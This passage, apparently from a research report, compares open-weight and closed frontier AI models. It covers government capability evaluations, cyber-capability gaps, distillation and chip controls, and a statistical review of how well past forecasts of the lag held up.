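| PortBench, private coding test | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, public hacking test | 32% | 71% |

Leaked questions can't explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the public hacking test. Both models score close to full marks on the first two tests, which are too easy to separate them. An index that relies on such tests will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

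In July, CAISI found a shorter lag for a different Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had rated the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, against 87% for Opus 4.8, and trailed by more on PortBench, with 42% against 61%. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on two other tests, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the lower scores.

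CAISI also tested the original R1 and published the scores in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. R1 scored 73% on GPQA Diamond, close to DeepSeek's own figure of 71.5%, but only 25% on SWE-bench Verified, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. Part of that gap comes from CAISI's tools and token limits, which tend to produce lower scores than other testers get. On Cybench, a hacking test, R1 scored 17% and GPT-5 scored 74%. R1 was therefore much closer to the frontier at answering hard questions than at carrying out long tasks.

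Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 56% on SWE-bench Verified, one point more than V3.1 and seven points less than GPT-5.

An American agency's verdict on Chinese models warrants caution. The White House directed CAISI to evaluate them, and its first report came with a boast from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw V4 Pro's results, and it has published findings that favor Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The lags CAISI estimated, six and eight months, also agree with Epoch AI's stricter average and the lower end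 of the private-test estimate.

### Cybersecurity

Governments watch models' hacking abilities especially closely because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber capabilities with two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special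 effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. Z.ai's announcement had made the model look stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

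These lags cover only gaps that open models have already closed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months can't show how long open models will take to match them.

Kimi K3, the subject of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), had not matched the strongest closed models in cyberattack ability by July. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on that test, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the average for the top American models as 76%. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step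 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. Yet it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, so a single figure for a model's lag can be very misleading about a particular skill.

A model can also be dangerous when it is well behind the frontier. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

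### Whether the gap is growing

Cloutier and colleagues disagree with the finding that the lag has grown since R1. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. They find that open models catch up with each era's first leading closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. An update to R1 matched o1-preview 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

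Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and the last step isn't quite a halving, since half of 8.5 months is about 4.3. The method also leaves out much of the gap, because it measures only how long open models take to match the model that began an era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Timing explains some of the disagreement. The 17-benchmark study came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the two models that most improved the open side's results in the summer of 2026. Raschka's figures show a shorter lag at release for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for R1, and AISI's show that the lag in hacking shortened too. But in September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, an unusual test that developers are less likely to have trained for. The lag may have widened during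 2025 and narrowed in mid-2026, but the evidence is too limited to establish either change.

### Unreleased models and real use

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes public, although its developer has usually had it for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They also estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Claude Fable 5. If that is right, Amazon Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release, but about 289 days after Anthropic had trained a model that good. Developers of open models also have delays before release, so the gap between what the two sides can build may be shorter than 289 days.

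Changes in release delays can alter the measured lag even if the pace of research doesn't change on either side. If a closed model comes out three months late, its open rivals look three months closer. Axios reported in August 2026 that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead.

Scores are also an imperfect guide to whether a model is useful. Cloutier and colleagues write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, and they offer no usage data, but R1's poor results on CAISI's coding and hacking tests make the general point believable. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, but people download models for many reasons, so this doesn't show how useful the models were. Kimi K2 Thinking beat R1 on all eight of CAISI's tests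 but got only a tenth as many downloads in its first month.

Cloutier and colleagues judged that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was by then processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The SemiAnalysis team still preferred Claude Fable 5 for its own work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the team's tests. The team attributed this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around its model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

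### Why the lag stays at a few months

Reproducing an advance is easier than making it first, and DeepSeek helped followers further by publishing how it trained R1. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats in each era, in which one laboratory pulls ahead with a new idea and the others work out what it did and copy it.

Much of the copying happens in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large collection of text, which can be quick and cheap, as it was for R1. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model, and said that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Experience helps too. *GLM-5.3*, in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that Z.ai has been developing its GLM models since 2021, longer than almost any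 other company has worked on a single line of models.

Distillation probably shortens the lag too, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible, since a distilled model learns mainly from the answers the original model gives, and Anthropic's public models have safeguards against hacking requests. But Moonshot may simply have spent little effort on hacking. If distillation is common, it would help explain why the lag is short but rarely disappears, because a developer can't copy a closed model's answers until customers can use it. If distilled models are also as brittle as Epoch AI suspects, distillation would fit the difference between results on public and private tests.

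A shortage of computing power has the opposite effect. US export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Because Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

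Chinese developers have made up for much of this with efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5, which CAISI considered V4 Pro's equal. If Amodei was right that training costs for a given ability fall about fourfold a year, the eight months between the two models would explain a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering, distillation or an error in the GPT-5 estimate would have to explain the rest.

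Chip limits can't fully explain the lag, because they don't apply to American companies. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind when it came out, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. The American companies at the frontier keep their best models closed. If one of them published its leading model's weights, the lag would fall to zero that day, regardless of China's chip supply.

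## Forecasts of the lag made after DeepSeek-R1

After DeepSeek-R1, forecasters shortened their estimates of the lag, mostly by about the right amount. In 2024 the usual estimate was that open-weight models took one to two years to match closed ones. In April 2026 a forecasting team expected an open-weight model to match Anthropic's strongest model in about eight months, and by one general index it took about seven. Predictions that the gap would vanish went too far. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than two prominent executives had expected by then.

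### Questions from 2025

On March 12, 2025, seven weeks after R1's release, 32 people answered Metaculus' *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score* (2025). The question would resolve yes if a Chinese model outranked every OpenAI model on Chatbot Arena at the end of that month. They gave this a 26% chance. It didn't happen, so their Brier score was 0.07.

Four months earlier, the RAND crowd had given a Chinese model a 24% chance of reaching the top three within a year. The Metaculus forecasters gave about the same chance to a harder feat with only 19 days left, even though a Chinese model would also have to beat GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. R1 had clearly raised people's opinion of Chinese developers.

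The Manifold market *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* had a deadline of the end of 2025. OpenAI had reported a score of 25.2% for o3 in December 2024, when models such as GPT-4 scored about 2%. A Chinese organization had to announce a higher score, and Epoch AI had to verify it. Traders put the chance at 23% in July and 15% in mid-December.

The answer was very probably no. In Epoch AI's data from that December, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 147 scored by the version of o3 that OpenAI had released in April. If the answer was no, the two forecasts scored 0.05 and 0.02. Neither question shows that people had become too optimistic about China. If two independent events have chances of 26% and 23%, there is a 57% chance that neither happens.

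Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, expected the supply of open weights to dry up. He doubted that DeepSeek would keep releasing its best models for much longer and wrote, "I give it 12 months, max." Manifold's *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?* quotes him and resolved yes in June 2025, but it didn't test his forecast because its creator, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, had started its window a year too early. DeepSeek's updated R1 therefore counted, although it came out in May, well within Ball's 12 months, and DeepSeek called it a minor upgrade. Mowshowitz admitted the "off by one" error and opened a second market with the dates set a year later.

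Ball's forecast was wrong, but only by a month. His deadline passed in March 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model in April.

State of AI's annual report, which had correctly predicted that an open model would beat o1, made a bolder 2025 prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, the model had to come first in a broad ranking, such as the Arena's overall table or Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and stay there through routine updates. A win in one subject would not count. By the summer of 2026, Chinese models had reached the top five in the Arena and third place on the index, but not first place on either.

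The same page cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". A forecaster could instead have started from Epoch AI's estimate, based on data up to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### How soon a rival would match Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It released a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By then, several people had predicted how long China or open-weight developers would need to catch up.

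The Edge Singapore reports that on April 14 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, estimated the American lead at three to six months. The same month, Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, gave December 15, 2026 as its average forecast for when an open model with Mythos-level capabilities would appear, with a 90% range from May 17, 2026 to May 29, 2028.

On May 5, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Fortune, 2026). He gave companies roughly that long to fix their software before Chinese models match Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. After Fable 5 came out, Elon Musk said that China would probably have a model of its class in the first quarter of 2027. The head of a Chinese competitor replied that it wouldn't take that long, according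 to Tom's Hardware.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to pass Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5 and about seven months after Mythos Preview. The table compares the forecasts with that date.

| Forecaster | When | Expected match | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | April 2026 | July to October 2026 | up to 4 months too early |
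| Sentinel (average) | April 2026 | mid-December 2026 | 6 weeks too late |
| Amodei | May 2026 | November 2026 to May 2027 | up to 6 months too late |
| Musk | Summer 2026 | January to March 2027 | 2 to 5 months too late |

Sentinel did best, though its range was two years wide and its question did not specify a test. The table also favors open models because it uses a general index, while Bessent and Amodei were talking mainly about hacking. When the British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July, it was far behind the strongest closed models at attacking software, and a high general score for its successor doesn't show that this gap has closed. If Amodei's forecast is about hacking alone, it has not yet been resolved.

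Musk's answer was close to what past data implied, though it looks slow. Adding Epoch AI's average Chinese lag of seven months to Fable 5's release date gives early January 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro took just under five months, near the short end of Epoch AI's range, but that lag was measured on a different index.

In July, Sentinel forecast something much easier to check. It gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6 in April 2026, so the remaining time in years was

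(160 − 151.6) / (points gained per year).

If Chinese models gained 14 points a year, as the frontier had, one would reach 160 in late November 2026. They had been slower, gaining about 10 points a year between R1, which scored 139.3 in January 2025, and Kimi K2.6. At that pace, one would reach 160 around the end of February 2027. Both dates fall before the deadline, though the second is close to it, so 73% was a sensible probability for a yes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on the Progress Index makes a yes more likely than it was in July.

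A reader asked Sentinel whether its two forecasts agreed. Sentinel replied that they seemed consistent, and that Chinese developers would get there if the trends continued. It said the main thing that might stop them was a chip shortage.

### A trend line that reached zero on December 3

Around June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed that the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the chart and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. He used the result as a title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, and jokingly advised readers to cash in their pensions.

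Dborin then showed why he didn't believe it. He repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks and averaged the lags. The trend was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Coding was the main exception, as its lag fell from 15 months to one or two. If coding was one of the 18, the other 17 lags must have grown by about 0.8 months on average to offset that fall, and Dborin found moderate increases in most of them.

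On that day, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count. The forecast of parity was therefore off by about three months, and the flat average was about two months too long. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, so neither comparison is exact. A notable open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, did come out that week, but it was even further behind.

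The flat average was even more accurate in forecasting when open models would reach a particular level. Adding just under five months to Fable 5's release date gives early November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, though a single match that close is partly luck.

A reader could have spotted two problems with the straight line in June. For the lag to shrink by half a month every month, open-weight developers have to cover a month and a half of the frontier's progress each month. They can do that for a while if they start far behind and can copy what others have worked out, but it gets harder as there is less left to copy. Extended to mid-2027, the line would also put open models months ahead, which would take original advances instead of fast imitation.

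Any line fitted to the lag is also sensitive to the last few points, so a chart drawn just after a strong open model comes out looks more encouraging for open models than one drawn just before. By September, the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* was reporting an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that looks much more like Dborin's flat average than his falling line.

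### Kimi K3 as a second test

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights 11 days later. Its 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model yet, though it uses only an estimated 50 billion of them for each token. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that Moonshot announced K3 "substantially outperformed" Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

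Independent results were good but less spectacular. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that K3 came first in the Arena's coding ranking, but these comparisons left out Mythos, which was not publicly available. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

K3's most impressive result was on a private test of office work, where developers can't have seen the tasks. It scored 1,543 and Fable 5 scored 1,574. If that scale works like the Arena's, Fable 5 would win only about 54% of direct comparisons. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

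Moonshot's K3 had a much smaller price advantage than R1 had. It cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $4 for Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis put K3's cost on its Intelligence Index at $0.94 per task, barely less than GPT-5.6 Sol's and about three times GLM-5.2's.

Investors reacted the next day, whereas they took a week to react to R1. *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026) reports that the South Korean and Taiwanese markets closed down more than 6% and Japan's fell 4%. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7%, and those of SoftBank, a big investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down 1.2% on Friday afternoon, compared with 17% on the day of the R1 sell-off. The largest reported fall was at another Chinese developer, Z.ai, whose shares dropped almost 30% in Hong Kong. Some investors evidently saw Moonshot's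 K3 as being as much of a threat to other Chinese developers as to American companies.

It is unclear how much of this was due to K3. Chip stocks were already falling, and Micron had lost 5.5% on Thursday. American attacks in Iran had pushed up the price of oil, and Deutsche Bank blamed worries about both technology and inflation. A claim that $314 billion had been "wiped" from the value of OpenAI and Anthropic also circulated. According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), the figure came from an analyst at the trading firm IG and referred to valuation estimates, since neither company was publicly traded.

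Policy analysts were more impressed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. He put the new gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that many in Washington were surprised and quotes Fedasiuk as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

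Describing the lag as "weeks" was an overreaction. Even on the day K3 launched, it was 12 weeks behind on the Progress Index and much further behind at hacking.

Nobody seems to have predicted K3's strength and release date. Gordon contrasts K3 with the expectations of Amodei and Musk, who had suggested that a Chinese model would come near America's best in late 2026 or early 2027. The comparison is a little unfair to both, because K3 did not fully match Fable 5 and fell well short of Mythos on the skill Amodei was discussing. Still, K3 came closer, and sooner, than either had suggested.

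Chinese models' performance shortfall against US models was already shrinking before K3 came out. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, calculated that it had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026).

If Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index holds up, a simple trend line might have forecast the lag better than the executives did. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *On Kimi K3* that the score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. He thinks Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in practical use and that, after correcting for this, K3 was about what one would expect from Moonshot at that size. He also thinks that size will be hard to repeat soon, and that distillation from Claude helped K3 but explains far from all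 of its performance.

### Forecasts that are still open

By late November 2026, opinion had shifted towards a longer lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, argues that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation and "maturing chip stacks". The last presumably means that Chinese chips and their software are not yet ready to replace Nvidia's. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic.

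The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides the most concrete evidence. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in overseas data centers to use them without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, and the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The claims about both companies come from anonymous sources.

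A slower schedule would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If one developer sets the pace and the frontier moves steadily, then

average lag = lag at release + half the time between releases.

If the lag is three months at release, the average lag is six months when a new model comes out every six months and nine months when one comes out every 12 months.

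However, China has many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. If Moonshot is late, another company may release something good, and China's leading company did change repeatedly in 2026. Having many developers protects against one company's bad luck, but much less against a rule that affects all of them in the same month. Smaller updates may fill some of the gaps. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, using an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it perform like models about three to four times that size.

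The restrictions may also reinforce each other. On November 17, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that learns from an American model needs less computing power. Blocking distillation would therefore hurt a company more if it is also short of chips. But past forecasts based on chip controls are a reason for caution. In October 2022, when the first controls came in, some experts put the American lead at three years or more, according to Chow, but R1 arrived 27 months later.

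Ahmed's forecast of a nine-month lag also means little without a stated measure. Open-weight models, the best of which were mostly Chinese, were already eight to ten months behind on private tests in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's figures for Chinese models include gaps of up to 14 months. A nine-month lag would be nothing new on those measures, but it would be about three times the lag on December 3 by Raschka's count.

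Some of the open forecasts depend on what the United States does. Anthropic, which has long argued for stricter chip controls, has published two scenarios for 2028 and treats the American lead in computing power as an advantage that the US government could squander. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distillation. The larger the second part, the more an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. If the homegrown part is larger, the lag would shrink by nearly a month for every month that American companies paused.

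## Whether the forecast errors show a systematic bias

Forecasts of AI prices and of the open-weight lag have underpredicted progress somewhat more often than overpredicted it, but too few of them are independent to show a systematic bias. The best evidence of bias concerns how fast algorithms improve, and forecasters who start from recent data on prices or lags have already mostly corrected for it.

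Forecast errors show a systematic bias if they lean in one direction across many independent forecasts that were chosen before the outcomes were known. One bad miss may be bad luck, and forecasts collected afterwards tend to be the ones people found memorable.

### Forecasts of dates and amounts

The table lists the recorded forecasts that gave a date or an amount. "Under" means the forecaster expected less progress or diffusion than happened. In 2024, Epoch AI and Carlini were describing past lags, so counting their figures as forecasts for o1 favors a finding of bias.

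| Subject | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Deciding event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, before R1 | November 2024 | Carlini's readers: cost of a million words in 2027 | Far cheaper, by his provisional verdict | Under | Cheap reasoning models |
| Price, around R1 | By February 2025 | Manifold traders: even odds that GPT-4.5 costs under $30 | $100 | Over | GPT-4.5 |
| Lag, before R1 | October 2024 | State of AI Report: open model passes o1 within a year | 3 months | None | R1 |
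| Lag, before R1 | November 2024 | Epoch AI: about 12 months | 4 months | Under | R1 |
| Lag, before R1 | November 2024 | Carlini's question on Manifold: 24 months | 4 months | Under | R1 |
| Lag, after R1 | March 2025 | Ball: DeepSeek stops releasing its best weights within 12 months | Released V4 Pro in month 13 | Under | V4 Pro |
| Lag, after R1 | October 2025 | State of AI: Chinese lab tops a broad leaderboard within a year | First only in coding | Over | Kimi K3 |
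| Lag, after R1 | April 2026 | Bessent: Mythos matched by July to October 2026 | November 2026 | Over | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Lag, after R1 | April 2026 | Sentinel: mid-December 2026 | November 2026 | Under | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Lag, after R1 | May 2026 | Amodei: November 2026 to May 2027 | November 2026 | Under | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Lag, after R1 | June 2026 | Dborin: lag stays just under 5 months | About 5 months | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
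| Lag, after R1 | Summer 2026 | Musk: January to March 2027 | November 2026 | Under | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Leaving out the two forecasts with no error, seven of the remaining ten are underpredictions. A sign test gives the probability of a result at least that lopsided if each error were equally likely to go either way. For seven or more out of ten it is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 176 / 1,024 ≈ 17%,

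where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get seven, eight, nine and ten underpredictions.

But these ten tests aren't independent, because R1 determined the outcome of two and Kimi K3.1 Pro determined the outcome of four. If we count each deciding event once, by the direction of most of its errors, four of the six are underpredictions. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the probability of four or more underpredictions would be (15 + 6 + 1) / 64, or 34%, so chance could easily produce this result.

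The test is also too weak to rule out a bias. With six events, the result would be convincing only if all six errors were underpredictions, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening by luck. Even if a bias made 70% of forecasters' errors underpredictions, all six would be underpredictions only 12% of the time.

### Yes-or-no questions

Probabilities need a different test, because the direction of each error depends entirely on whether the event happens. Someone who gives an event a 24% chance will seem to have underpredicted it if it happens and overpredicted it if it doesn't, even if 24% was exactly right. A fair test compares the number of events that happened with the sum of the probabilities given to all the events forecast.

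In August 2023, 103 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that an open model would be among the Arena's top five at the end of September. In May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a Chinese model topping the Arena by June 30 at about 2%. A late December 2024 snapshot of Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* shows what is apparently a 15% crowd forecast for 2025. That question resolved yes for a date before R1 existed, so it is a rare case where forecasters underestimated open models and R1 did not determine the outcome.

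| Subject | Asked | Event | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, before R1 | June 2023 | OpenAI cuts GPT-4's price by two thirds before 2024 | 43% | Yes |
| Price, before R1 | 2024 | OpenAI's prices fall 100-fold by March 2026 | 32% | Apparently not |
| Price, before R1 | December 2024 | A model matches o3 with at most a million tokens per question | 69% | Yes |
| Lag, before R1 | August 2023 | Open model in the Arena's top five within weeks | 1% | No |
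| Lag, before R1 | November 2024 | Chinese model in the Arena's top three within a year | 24% | Yes |
| Lag, before R1 | December 2024 | Frontier open model on January 1, 2025 | 15% | Yes |
| Lag, before R1 | January 2025 | Chinese model matches an o3 score by February | 20% | Apparently not |
| Lag, after R1 | March 2025 | Chinese model outranks all of OpenAI's that month | 26% | No |
| Lag, after R1 | July 2025 | Chinese model beats o3 on FrontierMath in 2025 | 23% | Apparently not |
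| Lag, after R1 | May 2026 | Chinese model tops the Arena by June 30 | 2% | No |

The probabilities add up to about 2.6, and four of the events happened. If the questions were independent and the probabilities right, four or more would happen about one time in five. The lag questions alone give two events against an expected 1.1, which has a probability of 31%. (The January question was all but settled by the end of that month, when Manifold traders put it at 2%.)

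R1 also bears on questions that aren't in the table, such as Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat*, which was about whether an open model would outperform o1-preview by the end of March. Adding more questions like that would make the table longer but not much more informative.

### Surprises that people remember

These forecasts were easy to find in late 2026, and surprises are easier to find than correct forecasts. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 possible AI advances a 20% chance, and four happen, as expected. A writer looking back a year later remembers all four, but only four of the 16 that didn't happen. Half of the eight remembered advances happened, so the forecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI.

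Selection can also make forecasters seem to overpredict AI progress. The blogger jessicata collects notable predictions every year and grades them when they fall due. Of 11 predictions about 2025, eight expected too much of AI and one expected too little. On a sign test, that has about a 2% probability of happening by chance, so it looks like much stronger evidence of overprediction than any evidence above of underprediction. But jessicata points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

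One of the eight was a forecast about diffusion, that an open model at o3's level, small enough to run in 256 gigabytes of memory, would be available by the third quarter of 2025. According to jessicata, DeepSeek released a model in the fourth quarter that scored about the same as o3.

Some questions also never get scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek's highest scoring* (2025) would have been a useful test after R1, but an administrator voided it. Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, found that only 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Other questions lack a record of early forecasts. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) records a final forecast of 99% that a model as good as GPT-4 would be downloadable before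 2025, which reveals little about what people expected in 2023.

Grading is a further problem. State of AI Report counted its later prediction about a Chinese lab as a hit because Kimi K3 led the Arena's web-development ranking, despite having specified that a "narrow subtask win" would not be enough. According to State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), only two of that year's ten predictions were hits, so this decision accounts for half the hits. The earlier prediction about o1 is a clearer case, because Fortune (2024) reported it three months before R1, so it can't have been written with hindsight.

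### A survey with fixed questions

A better test uses a list of questions written in advance and graded in full. AI Digest (2025) ran such a survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. It had 421 participants. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Question | Known at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
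| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

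The benchmark forecasts were good. Four of the five medians were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right, and a sign test counts a miss of 0.7 points the same as a miss of 20. The forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew developers were working hard on that test.

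The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion. The underestimate is striking because the respondents were unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did, close to the ideal 80%. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did, so those forecasters needed wider ranges as well as higher estimates.

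This survey suggests a slight tendency to underpredict, and a strong one for revenue. But it covers the progress of the best models, and forecasters can underpredict that without underpredicting how fast capabilities spread. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower matching it. If forecasters put both dates six months too late, they still get the lag right, and if their date for the leader is too late by more than their date for the follower, they underestimate the lag.

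### Three possible causes

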